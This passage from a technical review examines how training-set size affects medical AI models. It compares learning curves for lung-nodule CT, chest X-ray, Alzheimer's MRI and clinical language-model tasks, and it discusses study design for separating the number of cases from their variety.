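| 60% | 7,714 | 602 | 0.82 (0.75–0.88) |
| 11 clinicians, average | | | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) |

Doubling the training set from 10% to 20% of the full data added 0.05 to AUROC, and tripling it to 60% added only 0.03 more. The researchers placed the plateau at 60%, while RSNA's report put it at 80%. A test set with 59 cancers is too small to show which is right, because the interval at 20% includes the scores at all larger training sizes. Even though every model was tested on the same nodules, a real gain of 0.01 or 0.02 could go undetected.

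The number of cancers is probably a better guide for planning than the number of nodules. About 7.8% of the training nodules were malignant. A hospital where 2% of nodules are malignant would find about 50 cancers among 2,570, half as many as in the 10% subset above.

Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University who wrote a commentary on the study, pointed out that the training data were varied. The nodules came from 22 scanners by four manufacturers, and the trial recruited participants at 33 sites. A random fifth of the nodules still includes some from most of those sites, so the 20% result does not mean that 3,000 nodules from a single hospital would be enough.

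A flat curve is not enough to establish Archer's claim that the model had achieved the Bayes error rate, the lowest error any model could reach given the noise in the data. Curves also flatten when a particular network can't make use of more cases, or when the new cases resemble the old ones, and telling these causes apart takes further tests. Colin Jacobs, the study's senior author, expects that more examples of rare types, such as atypical cystic nodules, would still improve the model. If so, it has not reached the lowest possible error. Archer's warning that the results may not carry over to other models is easier to accept.

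The model combined a network that processes 2D slices with one that processes the nodule as a 3D block. Medical Xpress' *AI predicts lung cancer risk* (2021) describes an earlier algorithm with this design, which calculated the final risk by averaging the scores from a ResNet50 network for the 2D views and an Inception-v1 network for the 3D block. RSNA does not report whether Obreja and colleagues' networks were pretrained on other images. If they started from random weights, the curve applies to training from scratch, and fine-tuning a good base model might require fewer nodules.

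Obreja recommends spending money on varied scans and rare or difficult cases rather than on many similar ones. The advice is sensible, but random subsets of one collection can't be used to test it, because every subset has roughly the same variety.

### Chest X-rays with 8,000 to 40,000 images per disease

In *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026) pooled 17 public chest X-ray collections and trained models to recognise six conditions, plus a category for other abnormalities. Their classification models started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. To measure how performance changed with training-set size, they trained on 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 40,000 images per disease and tested on held-out images from the pooled collections.

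The last column below shows how much of the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1 the extra images closed, which makes conditions with different starting scores easier to compare.

| Condition | AUROC, 8,000 images | AUROC, 40,000 images | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.912 | 0.944 | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 0.841 | 0.891 | 31% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.866 | 0.898 | 24% |
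| Mass | 0.942 | 0.952 | 18% |
| Tuberculosis | 0.994 | 0.993 | none |

The score for pneumonia rose by about 0.02 with each doubling of the training set, so it had not levelled off by 40,000 images. The labels may be part of the reason, because software extracted many of them from radiologists' reports, and Khan and colleagues note that their quality varies most for diseases that require subjective interpretation. Average precision across the categories rose only from 0.47 to 0.51, so about half of the models' positive calls were false alarms even with the largest training set.

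The pooled collections contained only 3,929 distinct tuberculosis studies, so the researchers duplicated images to reach the planned totals. At 40,000 files, each study appeared about ten times on average. The AUROC of 0.994 also left almost no room for improvement on that test set. The flat tuberculosis curve therefore can't show whether images from 40,000 different patients would have improved accuracy, particularly at other hospitals.

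In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of files at 5,000 per disease and changed their source. Mean AUROC was 0.706 when all the images came from the ChestX-ray14 collection, 0.752 when they all came from MIMIC-CXR, and 0.771 with a mixture of four collections that supplied 1,250 images each. For masses, AUROC rose from 0.677 with one source to 0.885 with the mixture. But the researchers had again duplicated images where a single collection had too few, so the mixture may have contained more distinct cases as well as more variety.

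Khan and colleagues then tested the models on 3,031 X-rays from their own hospital in South Korea. Although the models had already been trained on a very large public collection, fine-tuning them on nine-tenths of the hospital's images, about 2,700, improved the results for most diseases.

### Alzheimer's disease on MRI, from 500 to 2,000 scans

*Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) is the Alzheimer's study most similar to a small hospital project. Its model sorted people into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, and normal. Cheng, Ray and Yang started from M3D, a model that had learned to match CT scans with text, because no public model of this kind had been trained on three-dimensional MRI. They froze most of its weights and trained about 12 million new ones.

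Without fine-tuning, M3D classified 54.9% of the test scans correctly. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose at every size:

| MRI scans for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | 66.8% |
| 1,500 | 78.8% |
| 2,000 | 81.3% |

The first doubling added 3.7 points and the second added 14.5, whereas a power law predicts that each doubling will add less than the one before. Chance could explain some of this pattern. The main test set had 268 scans from only 79 people, so the 95% interval around a score near 79% is about 5 points either way if all the scans are independent, and about 9 if only scans from different people are. Accuracy with about 1,500 scans also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The overall rise of 18 points is too large to dismiss, but these results are not enough to conclude that accuracy rises unusually fast between 1,000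 and 1,500 scans.

The training sets also included fewer patients than scans. The main set had 1,504 scans from 407 people, or almost four each. A project with one scan per person would get more variety from 1,500 scans than Cheng and colleagues did.

The training examples also included more than diagnoses. The researchers turned measurements such as hippocampal volume (the size of a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's) into short written reports, and trained the model to predict each person's score on a memory and thinking test. Adapting only the image side, with the test score included, gave 68.9% accuracy. Adding the reports and the other text-side changes raised it to 77.8% with the same scans, and extra layers that combined image and text features raised it to 78.8%. The total gain of about 10 points is larger than the gain from doubling the scans from 500 to 1,000, so a developer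 with only scans and diagnoses should expect lower accuracy from the same number of scans.

Cheng and colleagues report that their model, trained on 1,504 scans, outperformed MedBLIP, which was trained on 27,161. The two models effectively tied on the main test, at 78.8% and 78.7%, and the MedBLIP score came from its original paper. On scans from an Australian study, their model scored 71.3% and MedBLIP scored 80.8%. The comparison suggests that a good base model can save a lot of labelling, but it does not show that 1,504 scans can replace 27,161.

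### From hundreds of thousands of images to hundreds

Researchers were measuring how training-set size affects accuracy on medical images well before foundation models. Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2016) trained a network on about 128,000 retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its accuracy levelled off at around 60,000 training images.

Two later studies of chest X-rays differed on how much models gain from more than about 20,000 labelled images. Jared Dunnmon and colleagues at Stanford found that 20,000 were enough to train a model to sort X-rays accurately into normal and abnormal, and that more did not help much (Health Imaging, *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI to classify*). In *Effect of Training Data Volume on Performance of Convolutional Neural Network Pneumothorax*, Thian, Ng and colleagues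 (2022) combined two public collections to train models to detect a collapsed lung. Performance rose quickly up to about 20,000 images, then more slowly, and was still rising at the maximum of 291,000.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Every abnormal X-ray is a positive example for the first task, and many abnormalities are large. A collapsed lung can show up as only a thin line near the edge of the chest, and most X-rays in a general collection don't show a collapsed lung. A model trained to detect the condition from 20,000 images may have had only about a thousand positive examples.

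More recent base models have made much smaller training sets workable. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* (2024) reports a model fine-tuned on 507 lung nodules from the public LUNA16 collection. Its base model had already learned from CT images of other patients. The fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.944 (95% interval 0.907 to 0.972) on 170 other nodules.

That study also compared the foundation model with older base models on smaller training sets. The researchers froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on its features. The foundation model's features gave better results with 254 nodules and with about 100. Because all the models learned from the same nodules, this is good evidence that the base model itself reduced the number of labels needed. The advantage was smaller after full fine-tuning. An older model called Med3D reached 0.917, and the difference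 from the foundation model's 0.944 was not statistically significant.

Nechaev and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments with frozen encoders support the same conclusion. The older curves remain valid for models that had to learn what medical images look like from the labelled cases. A foundation model has already learned much of this from other images, and its reported training-set size includes only the labels added for the new task.

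A developer should still check whether the base model's earlier training suits the new images. Cheng and colleagues' base model, M3D, had been trained mainly on CT, and their curve was still rising at 2,000 MRI scans. Differences in the task and the number of diagnoses could also explain why it had not levelled off.

### Why comparing different studies misleads

The AUROCs of 0.944 from 507 nodules and 0.82 from 7,714 describe performance on different tasks. The LUNA16 labels record whether a radiologist suspected cancer from the scan, whereas the US trial recorded which patients turned out to have it. Predicting a radiologist's opinion is probably easier, because the radiologist formed it from the same image. The choice of benign nodules also affects the score. Larger nodules are more often malignant, so size is an easy clue when a test pairs large cancers with small benign nodules. The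 Danish test removed that clue by matching the nodules for size.

The same model can score differently on different test sets. Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025), in *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*, tested an algorithm trained on 16,077 nodules from the US trial. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on indeterminate nodules, whose risk is hard to judge, but only 0.79 on 180 cancers and 360 benign nodules matched for size. PanCan, an established risk calculator, scored 0.60 on the matched nodules, according to RSNA's *AI estimates lung cancer risk*. Changing the test set affected the algorithm's score more than increasing the training data from 10% to 60% of the nodules did in the table above.

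Even tests with similar names can differ in difficulty. *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, by Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, also used indeterminate nodules, and AI scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for 65 radiologists. A developer who set a target of 0.90 because of the earlier study might reject a model that was better than most radiologists on the harder test.

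In *Artificial intelligence for ovarian cancer diagnosis via ultrasound*, Garcia-Atutxa, Villanueva-Flores and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies of models that classify ovarian masses. After they excluded studies with more than 5,000 images, the rank correlation between dataset size and accuracy was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.41. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger datasets always went with higher accuracy, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

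Garcia-Atutxa and colleagues suggest that sound methods and varied data matter more than volume. They may be right, but the correlation can't show it, because each study contributed one point and the studies differed in much more than size. Two studies had 849 images each, but one sorted masses into two categories and reached 87.1% accuracy, while the other used three and reached 80.0%. The largest study, with 575,930 images, scored 88.8%, whereas one with 196 images scored 99.0%.

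Weak testing probably produced some of the highest scores. The reviewers rated each study's risk of bias, or how likely its methods were to distort the result. Accuracy averaged 96.1% in the six high-risk studies and 90.4% in the low-risk ones. A small study that tests on images much like its training images can easily score higher than a large one that tests on images from new hospitals.

More training data can improve accuracy within every study even if dataset size and accuracy are uncorrelated across studies. Suppose one team separates simple cysts from solid tumours and raises its accuracy from 93% to 95% by going from 150 images to 300. Another team distinguishes eight kinds of mass and goes from 84% to 88% with an increase from 1,500 images to 3,000. Doubling the data helped both teams, but a reader who saw only the final results would conclude that the smaller dataset was better.

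Small test sets also make these comparisons less precise. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI for invasiveness*, a 2026 review of models for a hazy type of lung nodule, covers 22 studies with a median test set of about 90 nodules. A measured accuracy of 90% on a test set that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. Only nine of the studies used external validation, and several of those used cases from a different period rather than a different place.

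For these reasons, a learning curve from one study, measured on one test set, is a better guide to dataset size than the final scores from forty studies. A developer can use published scores to choose a range of sizes to try, then measure the learning curve on images from local patients.

### Published sizes and what shaped each curve

The explanations in the last column are partly inference, since most of the studies did not vary those factors separately.

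| Task and source | Base model | Labelled images | Result | What hastened or delayed the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer risk, Obreja and colleagues, in RSNA's report | 2D and 3D networks, starting weights not given | Up to 16,077 nodules | 80% of the data matched all of it, and 20% came close to clinicians | Hastened by random subsets that kept most of the variety |
| Suspected lung cancer, *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* | Foundation model trained on CT | 507 nodules | AUROC 0.944, plateau not measured | Fewer labels needed because the base model already suited CT |
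| Pneumonia, Khan and colleagues | Trained on everyday photographs | 8,000 to 40,000 | AUROC 0.841 to 0.891, still rising | Delayed by label noise and varied appearance |
| Tuberculosis, Khan and colleagues | Trained on everyday photographs | 8,000 to 40,000 files from 3,929 studies | AUROC flat at 0.99 | Hastened by duplicates and a score already near 1 |
| Alzheimer's disease, Cheng and colleagues | Trained on CT and text | 500 to 2,000 MRI scans | Accuracy 63.1% to 81.3%, still rising | Delayed by a three-way diagnosis and the change from CT to MRI |
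| Normal or abnormal chest X-ray, Stanford study in Health Imaging | Convolutional network | 20,000 | Accurate, with little benefit from more | Hastened by a broad task with many positive cases |
| Collapsed lung, Thian and colleagues | Convolutional networks | Up to 291,000 | Fast gains to about 20,000, then slower ones | Delayed by subtle signs and few positive cases |

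## How many cases language models have needed

Language models have matched a human annotator on some tasks after training on fewer than a hundred labelled reports, but on others they were still improving with more than a million examples. Much of the difference comes from what the model has to produce. Finding a fact that a report already states takes few examples, and sorting notes into categories has taken roughly 1,000 to 5,000. Diagnosis is harder because the answer usually isn't written in the record, and the few published learning curves for it were still rising at the largest training-set size tested.

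### Extracting facts and sorting notes

In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Llama 3.1 8B, the language model from Je and Raffel's experiments, matched a second human annotator at extracting facts after fine-tuning on 100 breast, 95 kidney or 43 prostate reports, or on 72 reports about a group of blood disorders. The researchers tried only 25%, 50% and 100% of each training set, so the minimum could be lower. Average accuracy was 89.3% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but 80.3% at a tenth of that rate and 5.0% at ten times that rate. A team that tried only the highest rate might wrongly conclude that it needed more reports.

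Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, fine-tuned models to classify doctors' short notes on why they prescribed an antibiotic, such as "chest infection" or "UTI". The models had to mark which of 11 categories applied, including urinary, respiratory and preventive treatment. Clinical researchers labelled the 4,000 most common wordings from three Oxford hospitals, and the team trained the models on random subsets of 250 to 4,000 of them.

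Scores rose markedly between 250 and 1,000 wordings and only slightly after that. With all 4,000, the best model had an average F1 of 0.97 on Oxford prescriptions and 0.98 on prescriptions from a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away. These averages give common categories more weight, so poor results on rare categories lower them less than they would lower macro-F1.

Training on 1,000 wordings worked well because doctors repeat themselves. They had used 86,611 different wordings, but the 4,000 most common accounted for 84% of prescriptions, and many of the others recombined the same words. A random 1,000 of the labelled wordings would cover only about 21% of prescriptions on average, yet scores at that size were already close to the final ones, so the model wasn't just memorising a list.

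The best model, Bio+Clinical BERT, also benefited from its earlier training on medical text. An otherwise similar model first trained on books and Wikipedia averaged almost as high with the same labels (0.93), but its F1 for its worst category was 0.23, compared with 0.84 for Bio+Clinical BERT's worst.

In *SynthEHR-eviction*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a harder task, sorting clinical notes into seven categories of eviction from housing, such as pending, current or past. Single words can mislead, because a note may list an eviction under "history" even though it happened two months ago. A language model generated the training notes, and people checked them.

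One fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a macro-F1 of 0.748 with 200 training notes, 0.853 with 3,000 and 0.912 with 5,000, but its score fell to 0.850 with 10,000. On a second task, sorting notes about other social problems such as homelessness and lack of food, its score rose from 0.75 to 0.891 with 3,000 notes and improved little with more.

Yao and colleagues interpret the fall at 10,000 as overfitting. Chance may explain part of it, because the test set had only 308 notes, and the paper's main results give the same model an average of 0.888 with 5,000 notes, not 0.912. But several models got worse at 10,000, which makes chance a weaker explanation. The generated notes may also have been too alike. When the researchers replaced 30% of them with real patient summaries from published case reports, the share of such summaries that Qwen2.5-7B sorted correctly rose by 30 percentage points. (The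 starting point must have been a weaker version of the model, since the one in the main results already scored 82%.)

Neither of these tasks is diagnosis. A doctor who writes "UTI" has already decided what is wrong, and the model only has to recognise the words. The tasks also have few categories. Most of the eviction categories in Yao and colleagues' study had 750 training notes each, whereas 5,000 cases spread evenly over 500 diseases would give ten per disease. A plateau at 1,000 or 5,000 examples on a sorting task is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many cases a diagnostic model needs. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* reports that, with fewer than 5,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was enough for simple classification with well-defined criteria, but triage and clinical reasoning benefited from further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

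Performance also keeps improving up to larger training sets when the model has to combine information from a whole document. Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, trained two models to answer 16 questions about research papers on HIV drug resistance. They used training sets of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 papers and tracked four measures for each model. Seven of the eight curves were still rising, more or less steadily, at 250 papers. The other, one model's recall, improved with 50 papers and then dropped when the training set reached 250.

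In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), models learned to turn questions about a patient into database queries. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 10 patients to 30 and then 100, with no sign of a plateau. But fine-tuning made the models worse at querying types of records that were not in the training set.

### Answering medical questions about images and text

In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text, on about five million examples. These included medical images with captions, exam questions, conversations between patients and doctors, and general material such as charts. Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks rose from 52% without fine-tuning to 62% with the full training set. Most of the improvement came with the first quarter of the data, and the average had almost levelled off by the last quarter. The score on MedXpertQA,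 a set of expert-level questions and the hardest of the seven benchmarks, was still improving at full size.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. The table shows four benchmarks, with the scores when the researchers left out one kind of data from the last stage of training.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | All data | Without 2.7 million medical image examples | Without 173,000 medical text examples |
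|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 63.6% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| PathVQA | 44.1% | 61.9% | 45.2% | 60.2% |
| SLAKE | 67.2% | 83.1% | 69.0% | 82.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 22.3% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 24.0% |

The first three benchmarks account for more than three-quarters of the total gain. On PathVQA and SLAKE, nearly all of the improvement disappeared without the medical images. MedXpertQA depended more on text. Leaving out 173,000 text examples lowered its score by 2.7 points, while leaving out 2.7 million image examples lowered it by 1.1. A developer who saw only the average curve might stop collecting data or collect more images, even though the model needed more medical text to answer the hardest questions.

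A small validation set makes some of these curves hard to read. *The First Specialized Language Model for Nursing* (Khondaker, Harrington and Shehata, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate 125,000 nursing exam questions and found that gains slowed after 90,000. The curve was measured on only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the true plateau could be well below 90,000 or above 125,000. The generated questions covered only 1,830 concepts, with about 68 questions per concept.

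Adding written reasoning may reduce the number of questions needed. Khondaker and colleagues trained a model on 4,683 questions with step-by-step reasoning, less than 4% of their full training set. It scored 72.0% on their main test of 1,726 questions, compared with 76.3% for the model trained on the full set. The base model scored below 70%, so the smaller set produced about a third or more of the full gain.

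*ClinAlign* (2026) separates the effect of adding new questions from the effect of training longer. It describes reinforcement learning on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 distinct health questions, with the same total computation for each set, so training passed through the smallest set 40 times and the largest twice. Performance on a difficult set of health conversations rose with each increase in the number of questions, with the largest gains between 1,000 and 5,000 and smaller ones up to 20,000.

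### Diagnosing patients by ordering tests

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to start from a patient's complaint and physical examination, order tests, and revise a list of possible diagnoses as the results came in. Most medical benchmarks instead give the model all the facts at once.

One study began with 2,896 published case reports. A language model separated each report's opening information from its test results, so that a simulated hospital could release a result only when the diagnosing model ordered that test. If the report didn't include a test, the simulator replied that the test was unavailable.

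Two larger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, then worked through the cases as teachers. At each turn, they wrote a ranked list of diagnoses, the main open question and the tests to order next. The researchers generated three attempts at each case, then started further attempts from partway through, so that the same evidence could lead to different next steps.

They filtered the attempts using two knowledge graphs, which are networks linking related diseases and tests. The first filter cut everything after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the right answer as the first guess. The second removed turns in which the model ordered tests that had little connection to the next change in its list of diagnoses. This left 32,681 training examples from the same 2,896 cases, or about 11 per case.

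The researchers fine-tuned II-Medical-8B, a medical model with 8 billion weights, and tested it on 300 rare-disease cases of their own and on MedR-Bench, an existing set of clinical cases.

| Model | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| II-Medical-8B after fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Baichuan-M3, one of the teachers | 0.69 | 0.66 |
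| GPT-5.4, without this training | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The small model outperformed one of its teachers, which has about 30 times as many weights. A clinician also reviewed 100 of the rare-disease cases without knowing which model had produced each answer. By the clinician's count, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44% to 66% and cut the share of redundant tests from 49% to 18%.

Fine-tuning added 0.23 on both test sets. The 2,896 training cases can't have included many examples of each rare disease, so much of the gain probably came from skills that apply to any case, such as choosing useful tests and changing a diagnosis when the results contradict it. The MedR-Bench results are consistent with this. The fine-tuned model's tests matched those in the case reports better than GPT-5.4's did (F1 of 0.56 against 0.51), even though GPT-5.4 identified the disease correctly more often.

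#### Which examples helped

Hsu and colleagues first tried a simpler kind of training example, in which a language model reconstructed the path to the diagnosis in each report, with every test available and every result useful. Training on these ideal paths alone worked no better than asking the base model to follow the same structure. The model learned the layout of an answer but got stuck when a test was unavailable. Adding 10% of examples with no fixed layout improved both the choice of tests and the diagnoses.

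Using two teachers instead of one gave moderate gains when the researchers kept every attempt, and much larger gains when they kept only attempts that reached the right diagnosis. Starting new attempts partway through a case helped with both one teacher and two. Neither change added patients, so the same cases can produce larger gains if the examples show different sound ways to investigate them.

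The researchers also trained on five amounts of data, from about 1,000 to 32,000 examples. Accuracy rose at every step with their full filtering, but without filtering it dipped at 10,000 examples before recovering. Loosening the second filter kept 78% of the data instead of 53% but lowered final performance by 3.5%. Because several training examples can come from one patient, these results can't show how many more case reports would be worth collecting.

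#### How accuracy changed with the number of cases

A later experiment by Hsu and colleagues did vary the number of cases. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the right diagnosis and, by a smaller amount, for ordering tests that appeared in the report and did not lead it further from the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of cases for all four base models. The table gives the MedR-Bench scores for six models with no training cases, and with all 2,896 used first for supervised fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning.

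| Base model | No training cases | All 2,896 cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Medical Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The same cases improved some models far more than others. They raised the score of the general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B by 0.31, mostly through reinforcement learning, but raised that of MedGemma-27B, a medical model that started much higher, by only 0.09. The two models finished 0.03 apart. A target such as "3,000 cases" therefore means little without the name of the base model.

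The way the model interacts with the simulator also affects its score. II-Medical-8B, the medical Qwen3-8B in this table, reached 0.74 in the main experiment, but here it reached only 0.64 after supervised fine-tuning. In this later setup, the model could order only one test per turn and wrote shorter reasoning. Hsu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, and developers should keep the interface fixed while measuring a learning curve.

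All these results come from patients simulated from published case reports, which favour unusual diseases and leave out many routine tests. The simulator treats those tests as unavailable. An ordinary clinic sees common diseases more often and has fuller records, so accuracy there could rise faster as training cases are added, or level off earlier.

### Format, decision rule and disease knowledge

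These curves may differ because fine-tuning teaches a model the output format first, then the rule for making the decision, and last the features of particular diseases. The stages overlap, and none of these studies measured all three separately, but several results fit the pattern.

Models learn a report's standard headings and phrases early because every training example contains them. In *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026), a fairly small training set was enough for a model's reports to score well on similarity to real ones. The F1 for clinical findings was much lower and was still rising at about 1.5 million examples. The similarity score plateaued far earlier, so a developer who tracked only that score could have concluded too soon that more data would not help.

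A model that hasn't learned the answer format can also appear to lack medical knowledge. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) compares models trained on the same cases and diagnoses with and without written reasoning. Two of the models trained without reasoning, with 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights, gave their diagnoses in a readable format for only about 21% and 46% of cases, respectively. Their scores fell partly for that reason, and training on more patients might not have been the easiest way to raise them.

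The decision rule is how the task turns evidence into an answer, such as whether an eviction two months ago counts as current. One rule applies to many cases, so a model needs fewer examples to learn it than to learn about each disease, and sometimes a person can write the rule down instead of relying on examples. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on Yao and colleagues' eviction task rose from 0.515 to 0.878 when software improved its instructions using 140 labelled notes. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 notes gave 0.888. Tao and colleagues found that written if-then rules improved some of their models but added nothing after fine-tuning, probably because the models had already learned much the same rules from the examples.

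Disease knowledge is the slowest to improve because each case supplies so little of it. Suppose a training set has 3,000 cases spread evenly over 300 diseases. The output format appears 3,000 times, but each disease appears only 10 times. Another 3,000 cases would raise that to 20. In real collections, most new cases would be of common diseases, and some rare diseases would still have none. When two diseases look alike, the model also needs enough cases of both to learn what separates them.

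If the base model's original training already taught it about a disease, a few examples are enough to bring that knowledge out. If not, a better procedure for working through a case helps only to a limited extent. *EviDx* (2026) describes software that guides a model through a patient's record and medical references without fine-tuning it. On multiple-choice cases from the medical journal JAMA, the software raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 18% to 44%, but small models scored near zero in several settings when they had to name the disease without a list of options.

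A developer can find out which stage is limiting a model by scoring the three separately on the same test cases. The share of answers in a valid format measures the first. The number of errors in applying the task's rules to common diseases that the model already knows measures the second. Sensitivity for each disease measures the third, which is the most likely to need cases from new patients.

### Fine-tuned models and general ones

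Fine-tuned models often beat larger models that have had no training on the task. In *MERLIN-DDx*, fine-tuning raised macro-F1 by 7 to 9 points in models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the fine-tuned 8B model beat every untuned model tested, including one with 70 billion weights. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised diagnostic accuracy from 80.7% to 86.5% in a model that can run on local computers. GPT-5.1 scored 89.4%, but its lead over the fine-tuned model is small enough to be due to chance.

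The next table puts the main comparisons together. Each row compares models on the same test, but scores in different rows measure different things.

| Task and source | Fine-tuned model | General model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an antibiotic, Yuan and colleagues | F1 0.97 | 0.71, GPT-4 |
| Type of eviction, Yao and colleagues | Macro-F1 0.888 | 0.878, GPT-4o with improved instructions |
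| Medical questions with images, Xu and colleagues | 66.6% (32B model) | 65.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Medical questions in text only, Xu and colleagues | 61.8% (32B model) | 73.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Diagnosis by ordering tests, Hsu and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.81, GPT-5.4 |
| Diagnosis on a local computer, *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* | 86.5% | 89.4%, GPT-5.1 |

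Fine-tuned models beat general models most clearly on the antibiotic notes, a narrow task with fixed categories, although the general model in that comparison is also the oldest in the table. General models did better where the answer depended on broad medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues came out ahead in their row of the table, but their 32B model scored 30.9% on the expert-level MedXpertQA questions, compared with 52.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

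These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Every general model in the table is several months old, and most are more than a year old, so newer ones may already outperform fine-tuned models that only matched the older ones. The improvement in GPT-4o's eviction score shows how unfair it can be to compare a fine-tuned model with a general model given a hastily written prompt.

Medical fine-tuning can also make a model worse at a different medical task. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) tested how well models label changes in a patient's condition between radiology reports. MedResearcher-R1-32B, a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, did worse than its base model. Khondaker and colleagues' nursing model scored slightly below its base model on general medical questions, 71.0% against 72.4%, even though the researchers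 had merged the two models' weights to limit the decline.

A small fine-tuned model can still be the better choice at equal accuracy, because a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. It may also be much faster. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned model sorted 10,000 antibiotic notes in 83 seconds on one graphics processor, while GPT-4 took about 50 minutes through OpenAI's online service.

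## Separating the number of cases from their variety

A random sample of 1,600 patients usually includes more diseases and more unusual presentations than a random sample of 100. A disease that accounts for one case in 200 is missing from about 60% of random samples of 100 but from almost no samples of 1,600. An ordinary learning curve therefore can't show whether extra cases helped because there were more of them or because they were more varied.

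Whether the number of cases or their variety matters more affects what a developer collects next. If the number matters more, the next 500 cases can come from whichever clinic supplies them fastest. Adding variety means searching for particular patients, which makes each case more expensive.

### Designs that separate size from variety

To separate the two effects, a developer changes one and holds the other fixed. These four training sets would do that for a model that has to distinguish 100 diseases:

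| Training set | Distinct cases | Diseases | Distinct cases per disease | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few diseases | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Many diseases | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Many diseases, duplicated | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Many diseases, more patients | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |

The two sets with 1,000 files differ only in how many diseases they cover. The two sets with 5,000 files get the same number of training steps, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the 4,000 extra patients in one of them. The duplicated set has the same patients as the plain many-disease set, so any difference between those two comes from longer training.

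The choice of measure can determine which training set looks better. Suppose the 20 diseases in the few-disease set are the most common and account for 90% of patients. A model trained on that set might correctly diagnose 80% of those patients and none of the others, for an accuracy of 72%. A model trained on all 100 diseases might correctly diagnose 70% of patients with the common diseases and 40% of those with the rare ones, for an accuracy of 67%. But its sensitivity averaged over the 100 diseases would be 46%, compared with 16% for the few-disease model. The developer should therefore report results separately for diseases that both sets cover and diseases that only one covers.

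Published experiments often change both at once, as Khan and colleagues' mixture of four X-ray collections may have done.

### Repeated notes and new notes in ConfiDx

Zhou and colleagues tried to test size and diversity separately on their hospital notes. Their four fine-tuned models, named ConfiDx, diagnosed 12 heart, liver and hormonal diseases. They also had to recognise uncertain notes, those whose evidence did not meet the published diagnostic criteria. Half the notes were uncertain.

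For the size experiment, the researchers trained two of the models on 10% to 90% of the notes. For the diversity experiment, they repeated the notes in each reduced set until it was back to full size. The table compares the 10% results with the range for models without fine-tuning and models trained on all the notes. The number of steps follows from the paper's settings of ten epochs and four notes per step.

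| Training set | Distinct notes | Steps | Diagnostic accuracy | Uncertain notes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.06 or less |
| 10% of notes | about 1,700 | about 4,300 | 0.239 | 0.147 |
| 10% of notes, duplicated | about 1,700 | about 42,600 | 0.278 | 0.533 |
| All notes | 17,057 | about 42,600 | at least 0.33 | 0.59–0.66 |

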